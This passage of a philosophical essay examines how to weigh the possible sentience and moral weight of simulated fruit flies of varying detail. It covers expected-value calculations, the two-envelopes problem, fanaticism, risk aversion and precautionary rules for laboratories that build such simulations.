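If there are a million copies of model C, an illustrative threshold view gives a 40% chance that every copy has a real fly's full moral weight and a 60% chance that none has any. On an illustrative graded view, each copy certainly has 0.4 of a fly's weight. The expected total is equal to the weight of 400,000 flies on both views, but that total is certain on the graded view, while on the threshold view the actual total is either a million or zero.

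Having so many copies doesn't reduce this risk, because the copies are identical, so on the threshold view either all of them are sentient or none are. If each copy instead had its own independent 40% chance of being sentient, the total would almost certainly be within 2,000 of 400,000.

The difference matters to people who want to avoid risk. Suppose that real flies certainly feel pain, and that a laboratory can spare either the million copies or 300,000 real flies from the same painful treatment. The table shows how much harm each choice prevents, where one real fly's pain counts as 1.

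| Choice | Graded view | Threshold view, if model C is sentient (40%) | Threshold view, if it isn't (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the copies | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Spare the real flies | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

On the graded view, sparing the copies is clearly better. On the threshold view, sparing them still has the higher expected value, but there is a 60% chance that it does no good. Someone who especially wants to avoid wasting the effort might therefore spare the real flies instead.

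Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome would spare the copies. That leaves the 300,000 real flies in pain, but sparing the real flies leaves a 40% chance that a million copies suffer. A risk-averse laboratory therefore still has to decide whether it is more worried about achieving nothing or about leaving a great deal of suffering.

Further research is also worth different amounts on the two views. Suppose the laboratory could first run a perfect test of whether model C is sentient. On the threshold view, the laboratory would spare the copies if the test was positive and the real flies if it was negative. The expected harm prevented would be the pain of 0.4 × 1,000,000 + 0.6 × 300,000 = 580,000 flies, compared with 400,000 without the test. The test would therefore be worth using as long as it caused less harm than the pain of 180,000 flies. On the graded view, the test would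 be worth nothing, because the laboratory already knows how much each copy feels.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Suppose a reviewer finds that model C has 40% of the features she thinks matter for sentience. She could give it a 40% chance of feeling as much as a fly, or she could estimate that it feels 40% as much. Either way, the million copies count as 400,000 flies. If she does both and multiplies, she counts the same evidence twice, so each copy counts as 0.16 of a fly and the total falls to 160,000.

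The correct calculation is

expected weight = P(sentient) × expected weight if sentient

The second factor is how much model C's experiences matter if it is sentient. If the missing features only make it less likely that the model feels anything, this factor may be 1. If the reviewer can't decide which way to interpret her evidence, she should average the two results, not multiply them. Both are 0.4, so the average is also 0.4.

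Multiplying the two figures would be right if they rested on different evidence. For example, she might give model C a 40% chance of sentience because she doubts that point neurons can support experience, and separately argue that any pain it felt would be weaker without the chemical signals the model leaves out.

Some published estimates for insects already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying them by that probability again counts it twice. The definition of "sentient" also affects both the probability and the weight. If even a trace of feeling makes a simulation sentient, its probability of sentience may be high and its weight, if it is sentient, very small. If "sentient" means feeling about as much as a fly does, the probability is lower and the weight higher. Either definition works, but combining the low probability from the second with the small weight from the first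 gives a figure that is far too low.

In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo uses "double counting" differently. He applies it to Kagan's hierarchical view, which may be mistaken as a moral view but isn't a mistake about probability.

### The two-envelopes problem

Even someone who counts each piece of evidence once can get very different answers depending on the unit. Suppose a simulated fly is equally likely to be worth 1 real fly or 0.01 real flies. If the real fly's weight is fixed at 1, the simulated fly's expected weight is

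0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

If the simulated fly's weight is fixed at 1 instead, the real fly is equally likely to be worth 1 or 100 simulated flies, an average of 50.5. That makes the simulated fly worth 1/50.5, or about 0.02, of a real one. The hypotheses and probabilities haven't changed, but the second answer is about 25 times smaller. In a choice between helping ten simulated flies and helping one real fly, the first calculation would favour the simulated flies and the second would favour the real one.

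The name comes from a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another. Whichever envelope someone picks, the other seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much, which averages to 1.25 times as much. So it seems they should switch, and then, by the same reasoning, switch back.

Tomasik gives an example with animals in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on his website Reducing Suffering. Someone can spare either one person or two elephants from pain. There is a 50% chance that all individuals count equally and a 50% chance that they count in proportion to their neurons. He assumes an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a person, using an old estimate he knows is wrong. Measured against the person, the two elephants are worth either 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25, so it seems best to help the elephants. Measured against the two elephants,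 the person is worth either 0.5 or 2, again an average of 1.25, so it seems best to help the person.

Holden Karnofsky described the same problem in 2018, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was deciding how to divide its money between helping people and animals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that chickens count 1% as much as people and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. If we fix a person's weight, a chicken's expected weight is 0.5% of a person's, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If we fix a chicken's weight instead, a person might be worth an astronomical number of chickens, and even a 10% chance of this would be practically enough to make helping the people better. Karnofsky finds it more intuitive to fix the person's weight, because there seems to be more at stake in the world if animals matter, but he sees no clear principle for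 choosing.

### Doubts about facts and doubts about values

Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved if the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose someone measures happiness by the activity of certain neurons and already knows that one person would have 1 unit of it. Two elephants together are equally likely to have 0.5 units or 2. Their expected total is 1.25 units, which is more than the person's, so there is no reason to switch back to favoring the person.

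He thinks the problem can't be solved if the doubt is about values. Someone who thinks elephants count for less can multiply every value they assign by 1,000 without changing any of their choices, but this greatly changes the average of the two moral views. In his example, the average becomes 500.5 for the person and 251 for the two elephants, so the elephants no longer come out ahead. Since nothing makes one scale the right one, he warns against averaging moral weights when the disagreement is moral.

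A comment on the online essay *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* explains that giving one hypothesis bigger numbers has much the same effect as making it more probable. In the fly example, fixing the simulated fly's weight gives the same answer as fixing the real fly's weight would if the probability that the simulated fly is worth only 0.01 were 100 in 101 instead of 1 in 2.

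The essay argues that people should fix the weight of human experience, because they know directly how bad their own suffering is. Learning that the human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion doesn't make anyone's headaches matter less. Luke Muehlhauser gives the example of spraining his ankle and not noticing for five seconds, until he feels a rush of pain. Whatever that pain is, he hopes fish feel nothing like it. If fish have only what went on in him before he noticed the pain, he isn't sure he cares. On this approach, whether other animals have anything like human pain, and how much, is mostly a question of fact. The essay compares this to discovering that ice is a form of water. Someone who valued water would learn that there was more of it than they had thought, but nothing new about its value.

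If human experience is the fixed point, neither fly's weight has to stay the same across hypotheses. The simulated fly's expected weight then depends on whether people are unsure about the real fly or the simulated one. The table gives illustrative weights for a fly's pain, with a comparable human pain counting as 1.

| What is in doubt | Real fly | Simulated fly | Simulated average ÷ real average |
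|---|---|---|---|
| How much the simulation has lost | 0.01 | 0.01 or 0.0001 | 0.505 |
| How much living tissue adds to a real fly's pain | 0.0001 or 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Either 0.505 or 0.02 can be right, depending on what we are unsure about. For the fly models, 0.505 usually seems the better choice, because we start with a real fly and ask what the simulation has lost. Someone would get 0.02 only if they were sure how strongly the simulated fly feels pain but unsure about the real one.

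The simulated fly's moral weight also can't serve as the fixed unit if the fly might feel nothing. If there is a 60% chance that its weight is zero, comparing anything with it could mean dividing by zero. The essay makes the same point about chickens.

### What fixing human experience doesn't settle

People are also unsure how different human experiences compare. An unpleasant feeling might matter half as much as a frustrated wish or twice as much, so the two-envelopes problem arises again within a single person. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* suggests doing the calculation separately for each human reference point and combining the results only where the reference points can be compared. It argues that this often wouldn't lower chickens' expected weight much. If every moral reason that applies to a person is at least half as likely to apply to a chicken, and has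 at least a hundredth of the strength when it does, the chicken's expected weight is at least 0.5% of the person's, whatever the reference point.

Another objection is that a brain might contain many conscious subsystems that its owner can't report. If their number grew fast enough with the number of neurons, a single whale could have more expected moral weight than all living people. The essay calls this absurd and argues that how to count overlapping subsystems is mostly a moral question, and that a tiny chance of such rapid growth shouldn't determine people's priorities.

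Using human experience as the fixed standard for moral weight could also lead to disagreements that nobody can resolve. Intelligent aliens might agree with people on nearly all the facts but measure moral weight against their own suffering. Each species could then give the other more weight than the other gave itself. The essay's reply is that the two species don't know exactly the same facts, because neither knows what the other's suffering is like.

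This is a reasonable defence if there is a fact about how closely a simulated fly's pain resembles a person's. Tomasik doesn't think there is, so on his view two people could know everything about model C and still disagree, one giving it a weight of 1 and the other 0.01. Their disagreement would be about values, and it would be arbitrary to assume that human pain had the same value on both people's views.

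### Deciding without a common scale

We can still combine moral views that have no common scale when making a decision. The simplest way is to assign 0 to the worst possible outcome under each view and 1 to the best. In Tomasik's example, this makes helping the person and helping the two elephants equally valuable. But he rejects this as a general rule because it would favour selfishness, since people can bring their own lives closer to the best possible much more easily than they can do the same for all the animals on Earth. William MacAskill adds that the rule doesn't work for views that have no best or worst outcome.

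Tomasik prefers a parliament in which each moral view has a faction, and the factions bargain over how to use money or effort. If half the members gave a simulated fly the weight of a real one and half gave it a hundredth of that, they could split the money instead of averaging the weights. But someone has to decide how many seats each faction gets, and the bargaining produces a set of decisions rather than a single moral weight for model C.

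Open Philanthropy's plan in 2018 was similar. It expected to divide its money into separate budgets, each based on different moral and practical assumptions, and to allow trades between them. Karnofsky gives an example of why using a single total might be a mistake. Suppose that, on the averaged weights, each dollar spent helping hens does the equivalent of 5 years' good to a person, while the best ordinary charities for people need $500 to do one year's good. Then a rare chance appears to do a person 2 years' good for every dollar, a thousand times the usual rate. Maximizing a single total would still mean spending all the money on hens. Karnofsky finds it appealing to take such an exceptional chance when doing so sacrifices little by the other view's standards.

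He also points out that some people refuse to give animals any weight because they distrust numerical guesses about moral weight. Anyone who turns that distrust into a probability and adds it to the calculation assumes that these people are wrong. The same applies to people who distrust any number for a simulated fly. But separate budgets don't avoid the hard judgement entirely, because someone must still decide how large each one should be.

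*Multiplier arguments are often flawed* recommends making a table of what each option is worth under every credible theory, instead of looking only at the theories that favour one option. The table shows which hypothesis is producing a large average, though it doesn't solve the two-envelopes problem.

### Borderline cases in the sum

The formula needs a definite weight for every hypothesis, which is a problem if it might be indeterminate whether a simulation is sentient. Suppose there is a 30% chance that model C clearly has a fly's full weight, a 20% chance that it clearly has none, and a 50% chance that it is a borderline case. The two clear cases add 0.3 and 0 of a fly's weight to the sum. Philosophers disagree about what the borderline case should add.

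If "sentient" has an exact boundary that nobody can find, a borderline case is another kind of uncertainty, and the formula applies as usual.

If truth comes in degrees, a claim's degree of truth might take the place of a probability. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams describes a principle on which a person's degree of belief in a claim should equal the claim's average degree of truth across possible situations, weighted by how likely each situation is. If "model C is sentient" would be 0.6 true in the borderline case, the result is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.6. But this is a degree of belief, and using it as a moral weight would still assume that a borderline being's interests count in proportion to how true it is that the being is sentient.

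If the claim is neither true nor false, there may be no such degree to use. Williams (2014) argues in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* that rational people then have to choose arbitrarily how to resolve the matter. Instead of using 0.6, someone who resolved it in favour of sentience would give model C an expected weight of 0.8, and someone who resolved it the other way would give it 0.3.

Birch (2021), in *Ethics and the Mind-Body Problem*, similarly distinguishes uncertainty from indeterminacy. If people are uncertain whether an animal is conscious, they can in principle use probabilities to weigh its interests against another's, however hard the probabilities are to estimate. But if they know that its consciousness is indeterminate, he thinks it is very unclear what they should do, even in principle.

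This may rarely matter for animals. Birch and Dung both expect ordinary borderline cases of consciousness to be uncommon, because natural categories tend to have few members near their edges. For example, every living mammal clearly has a neocortex, even if some of its ancestors were borderline cases. This reasoning is much less reassuring for simulations, because programmers can build any intermediate model they like and could run a million copies of a borderline one.

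It helps to do the calculation twice, first giving the borderline case no weight and then full weight. A million copies of model C would count as between 300,000 and 800,000 flies. Sparing the copies would be better than sparing 200,000 real flies on either calculation. Whether it would be better than sparing 500,000 depends on how much weight borderline sentience should get, which no experiment on model C could settle.

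## Should vast numbers of crude simulations outweigh a few detailed ones?

A crude simulation may be so cheap to run that the number of copies matters more than each copy's low expected weight. For a fixed computing budget,

total expected weight = budget × (expected weight per organism ÷ cost per organism)

Coarse-graining therefore lowers the total only if weight falls by a larger factor than cost.

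Suppose, for illustration, that model C, the point-neuron fly, costs one unit of computing and has an expected weight of 0.4 of a real fly. Model D, the trained controller, costs a thousandth as much and has a weight of 0.01. One unit then pays for either a single copy of model C, with a weight of 0.4, or 1,000 copies of model D, with a total weight of 10. (The costs are invented. Simulating the physics of a moving body takes a lot of computing, so a real model D might be no cheaper than a real model C.)

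A firm threshold above model D reverses the result. If someone is certain that sentience requires something model D lacks, such as a fly's wiring, any number of copies has a total weight of zero. Someone less than certain would still have to be very confident, because the 1,000 copies count for less than the one copy of model C only if each has an expected weight below 0.0004. If a sentient model D would have a fly's full weight, its probability of sentience would have to be below 1 in 2,500. For model E, the fly made of a few rules, the figure would be 1 in 2.5 million if it needed a millionth of model C's computing power.

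When nobody knows where the threshold is, the largest expected total can come from models that probably feel nothing. In the million-step series from the molecular fly to the few rules, suppose again that the last sentient model is equally likely to be anywhere between 400,000 and 900,000. If the cost of running a model halves every 50,000 steps, the expected total is greatest at about model 828,000, which has only a 14% chance of being sentient. The budget for one copy of model 400,000 would run about 377 copies of this one, so the expected total is about 54 times as large.

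Under the power rule for neuron counts, weight is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power k. If the computing required is proportional to the number of neurons, smaller brains give more weight per unit of computing whenever k is below 1. At k = 0.19, which fits some published estimates, halving the neurons and doubling the copies raises the total weight by about 75%. At k = 1 the total stays the same, and at k = 2 it halves.

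A large total counts in favour of running the simulations if the flies enjoy their lives, and against it if an experiment hurts them. A laboratory that wants to do as little harm as possible should then run one copy of model C instead of 1,000 copies of model D.

### Ants, nematodes and server farms

Classical utilitarians think people ought to bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Derek Parfit pointed out that, on this view, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He called this the repugnant conclusion. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) examines what the view implies for large numbers of very small beings. In Sebo's version, classical utilitarians should say that people ought to create a vast population of ants instead of a small population of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total.

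Sebo's second argument, "Pascal's bugging", adds doubt about whether the beings are sentient. It adapts a puzzle in which a mugger promises ever larger rewards, until even a tiny chance that he will pay seems worth the victim's money. In Sebo's version, the beings certainly exist but almost certainly feel nothing. His example is nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each, which may together have more neurons than any other group of animals. There could be even more simulations than nematodes, and Sebo notes elsewhere that people may be able to create far more artificial beings than biological ones.

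He thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory. They seem implausible, but human self-interest would make them seem so even if they were true. In practice, he expects utilitarians to avoid them for now. Insects' lives are hard to make good because most insects die young, and humanity's survival may matter more because it affects how many beings can live well in the distant future.

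The first of these practical reasons is weaker for simulations. A programmer can remove predators and hunger from a simulated fly's world, and no simulated fly has to die young. But it is hard to tell whether anything that happens to a crude model would feel good. If pleasure and pain seem equally likely, the expected value of creating more copies is about zero, however many there are.

*The Moral Circle*, Sebo's 2025 book, takes a more moderate position than the article. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask whether his principles would still allow a world in which people live modestly as maintenance workers for server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion happy minds. They leave open whether to accept such a world or reject the principles.

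### Fifty thousand good deals

Accepting Sebo's conclusions about tiny probabilities also means accepting what philosophers call fanaticism. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) defines a fanatical theory as one on which a tiny chance of enough value is always better than a smaller guaranteed amount. Barrett finds this extremely counterintuitive.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems clearly worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

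Coarse-graining could involve the same kind of trade-off. Suppose each simplification makes it possible to run ten times as many happy simulated flies and lowers the chance that they feel anything by 0.1%. Each simplification looks like an improvement, but enough of them would result in a vast number of programs that almost certainly feel nothing.

We can respond in only three ways. We can accept the final deal, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. We can refuse one of the swaps however much it offers, which they call timid. Or we can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods, and say the case against timidity is, if anything, stronger for suffering. Timidity about suffering fits most naturally with the idea that extra bad lives eventually stop making things much worse,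 but a bad life doesn't seem to matter less because many others already exist.

### Rounding down to zero

A simple way to be timid is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. This wouldn't exclude model D, because 1% isn't especially small. Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to probabilities of one in a million or more. A cut-off might still exclude model E.

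One problem is that the same risk can fall above or below the cut-off depending on how people divide it up. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone could ignore that risk at every crossing, but it adds up over a lifetime, and a country where everyone ignored it would have many more accidents. People can divide theories of consciousness in the same way. A 1% chance that model D is sentient might consist of 20,000 detailed hypotheses, each with a probability of one in two million. Someone who checked them one by one against a cut-off of one in a million would ignore them all.

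Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives a similar example. A player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result is so unlikely that a strict cut-off would exclude it. Pruss concludes that the rule should be amended rather than abandoned.

Rounding a small chance of sentience down to zero also distorts other decisions. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that excluding a possibility affects every choice where it is relevant. If a laboratory treated model E's chance of sentience as zero, it would have no reason, for the fly's sake, to delete a pointless "pain" signal, even if doing so took one keystroke.

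Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* presents a more limited version, which applies to low probabilities that express people's own uncertainty but not to objective chances such as those in a lottery. This has some appeal for model E, since a one-in-a-billion probability that it is sentient would be little more than a guess. But a guess can be too low as well as too high, so poor evidence alone doesn't make zero the best estimate.

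### A thousand copies, one answer

All copies of model D run the same program, so either every copy is sentient or none is. If model D has a 1% chance of being sentient, the chance that at least one copy is sentient is 1% whether there is one copy or a billion.

Varying the design helps only if the doubts about each design are independent. Hayley Clatterbuck, in an analysis for Rethink Priorities, imagines a donor who splits his money among five small farmed animals, including shrimp and honeybees, to improve his chance of helping a sentient one. He gives each species a 10% chance of being sentient. If those chances were independent, he would have a 41% chance of helping at least one sentient species. (Clatterbuck's figure of 50% comes from adding the five chances.) But if sentience evolved only once, perhaps all five species have it or none do.

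An even more basic doubt applies to all simulated flies. Searle and the defenders of integrated information theory think that an ordinary computer has little or no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Someone who gives these views a combined probability of 50% has at most a 50% chance of helping a sentient being by helping simulated flies, even if the flies have a hundred different designs. Dividing the money between simulated and living animals would spread the risk better.

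Mistakes about what a simulation feels would also repeat in every copy. For example, a programmer might think a signal is pleasant when it actually hurts.

### What are people afraid of getting wrong?

These shared errors don't change the expected total, but they matter to risk-averse people. Rethink Priorities compares three kinds of risk aversion, using invented figures for shrimp and people. One project would help 100 million shrimp, each with a 10% chance of being sentient, by 0.01 units of welfare. Another project of similar cost would help 1,000 people by 40 units each. The table shows how much better each project is than doing nothing.

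| Attitude | Helping the shrimp | Helping the people |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about risk | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes | 190,000 | 40,000 |
| Averse to making no difference | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The last two rows give extra weight to bad results by squaring the probability of better ones. Someone who fears the worst outcomes gives extra weight to a world in which vast numbers of shrimp suffer, while someone who fears wasting effort gives it to a project that achieves nothing. For the second person, a 10% chance of success counts as only 1%.

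The same calculation shows why it matters whether a low weight means a low probability or a weak feeling. Suppose a donor who fears making no difference can spare either one copy of model C or 1,000 copies of model D from pain. If the weights of 0.4 and 0.01 are probabilities of having a fly's full weight, the donor squares them, valuing the first option at 0.4², or 0.16, and the second at 1,000 × 0.01², or 0.1. The donor therefore spares the single detailed fly. If model C certainly feels 0.4 as much as a fly and model D certainly feels 0.01 as much, neither option risks achieving nothing, so the donor values them at 0.4 and 10 and spares the crude flies.

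Hilary Greaves and colleagues object that people who care about making a difference care about their own role, not about how the world goes. Clatterbuck reasonably replies that anyone could also care about the number of possible futures in which an action leaves the world better off. But this attitude makes more sense for donors than for builders. A donor who helps a program that feels nothing has wasted some money, but a builder who runs a program that suffers has made the world worse, which people who want to make a positive difference should especially want to avoid.

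Under the same squaring rule, running 1,000 copies of model D in pain has a value of −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000, or about −20. Without risk aversion it would be −10. Running one copy of model C in pain has a value of −1 + 0.6², or −0.64. Risk aversion led a donor to favour the detailed fly, but it gives a builder a stronger reason to worry about the crude ones.

Aversion to ambiguity, the third kind, is a reluctance to act on poorly supported probabilities. Someone who has seen a coin land heads about half the time in 1,000 tosses has much better grounds for betting than someone who says "50%" because they know nothing about the coin. Probabilities of sentience for crude simulations are more like the second person's estimate. An ambiguity-averse donor could help better understood animals or fund research instead. But beings would then get less protection the less anyone knew about them, so a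 company could keep protection for its simulations weak by never studying them.

Large numbers can still win under each of these attitudes. Clatterbuck finds that a project to help a million chickens, which are given a 90% chance of being sentient, beats the one for people even when the donor fears making no difference. A project to help a million copies of a probably sentient simulation could also beat the one for people.

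### Can small pains outweigh a large one?

Another way to stop large numbers from dominating is to deny that enough small benefits always outweigh a large one. Many people think it is better to save one life than to cure any number of mild headaches. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, considers whether the same could be true of animals whose lives can contain very little welfare. If no number of comparatively tiny benefits to others can outweigh a benefit to one being, then no number of such animals could outweigh one human life.

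Lohmar rejects this argument. He imagines a species whose welfare can be a million times greater than a person's. Anything a person could gain would be tiny compared with saving one of these creatures, so the same principle would require letting any number of people die to save it, which he finds clearly wrong. It would also be convenient for humans if the cutoff for benefits that count happened to fall just below their own.

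Lohmar also argues from fairness and empathy. If no number of small animals could outweigh one human life, we would almost never help them, because the same resources could nearly always be used to save a person. The greatest joy a simple creature can have is still the best thing in its life. He tentatively proposes that a benefit should count against a larger one if it is large enough either in absolute terms or relative to what the being's life can contain. On this view, enough bees' lives can outweigh a human life, though no number of headaches can.

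If Lohmar is right, we can't dismiss a crudely simulated fly's worst pain just because it is small. But faint discomforts well below that worst pain might be like the headaches, in that no number of them would outweigh a real fly's severe pain. The difficulty is deciding what is normal for a program whose range of feeling a programmer can change.

Even the view Lohmar rejects would hardly affect model D. He reserves the term "low-welfare" for species whose welfare ranges are several orders of magnitude smaller than a person's, such as less than 0.1% of it. Model D's weight is a fortieth of model C's, which isn't tiny by that standard. And if its weight of 0.01 represents a 1% chance that it feels pain as badly as a fly does, only the probability is small.

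Refusing to add up small pains seems the weakest of these responses, because it would dismiss a being's worst suffering. Risk aversion is more defensible if builders apply it to the harm they might cause as well as to the effort they might waste.

### Rules for people who build simulations

Laboratories need advice they can follow before these problems are solved. In 2014 the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed that people should assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a laboratory would treat models A and B like real flies, and probably model C too, although its neurons fire unrealistically in places. The rule is easy to apply, but it covers only copies of a brain, so it leaves out models D and E. It also protects an emulation only as well as people protect the original animal, and few laws protect fruit flies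 in laboratories.

Birch's rule about proportionate precautions applies to what he calls sentience candidates. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* explains that a candidate must have a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and that there must be enough evidence to identify what might harm it and to design precautions. Birch includes all adult insects because they have a brain structure called the central complex. He classes insect larvae and nematodes only as priorities for investigation.

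Models A and B would keep that structure in detail, and model C keeps its wiring, so someone who thinks function matters more than living tissue could count all three as candidates. Model D would probably fail on both counts, since nobody knows what would be bad for it. A proportionate precaution for model C might be to activate the neurons that signal injury only for as long as an experiment requires.

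Birch wants panels of citizens to decide whether a precaution is proportionate by asking if it is acceptable in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that nearly everything depends on the word "proportionate", and that panels of people will favour people. They calculate that if insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, a panel that represented every species by its expected sentience would give insects about a hundred seats for every seat it gave humans. Simulations would make such a panel easy to manipulate, because anyone could gain seats by running more copies.

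A checklist could make the decision less open-ended. In 2021, Birch's team published a framework that assesses invertebrates on four criteria about their nervous systems and four about their behaviour. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell, 2025) defends it with some changes. For simulations, the behavioural criteria would have to exclude trained behaviour.

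Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise people not to create beings whose moral status is unclear. This would rule out models A to C, because experts disagree about whether even living flies are sentient, so a perfect copy would be an unclear case too. It would also rule out model D, unless its builders could be confident that it felt nothing. Following the advice would prevent many mistakes, but it would also prevent research that might spare living animals from experiments.

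Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley propose preventing suffering in digital minds by monitoring a system for the functional states that go with suffering and stopping those states from occurring. They use a version of the dancing-qualia argument to link such states to experience. That link is weakest for flies, which have no known beliefs about their experience.

None of this advice was written for the five fly models, so the table shows only one way to apply it.

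| Advice | Models A and B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg: assume what is true of the original | treat like a fly | probably treat like a fly | not covered | not covered |
| Birch: take proportionate precautions | take precautions | probably take precautions | investigate, at most | none needed |
| Schwitzgebel and Garza: avoid unclear cases | don't build | don't build | don't build if in doubt | may build |
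| Saad and Bradley: monitor and prevent suffering | monitor likely pain states | monitor, with less to go on | no known pain states | a "pain" number is easy to monitor but may mean nothing |

The sharpest disagreement about models A to C is between Sandberg, whose rule allows a laboratory to run them with care, and Schwitzgebel and Garza, whose advice would stop it from building them. If 1,000 copies of model D run for the price of one model C, the expected-weight calculation makes model D the greater concern, but Sandberg's rule doesn't cover it and Birch's would require little.

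Builders can partly close this gap with little effort, because copies inherit precautions as well as errors. If model D's training used a punishment signal that is no longer needed, deleting the signal once removes it from every copy made afterwards. A 1% chance that the simulated flies are sentient might not justify cancelling an experiment, but it easily justifies a one-minute edit that would protect a thousand of them if they are.
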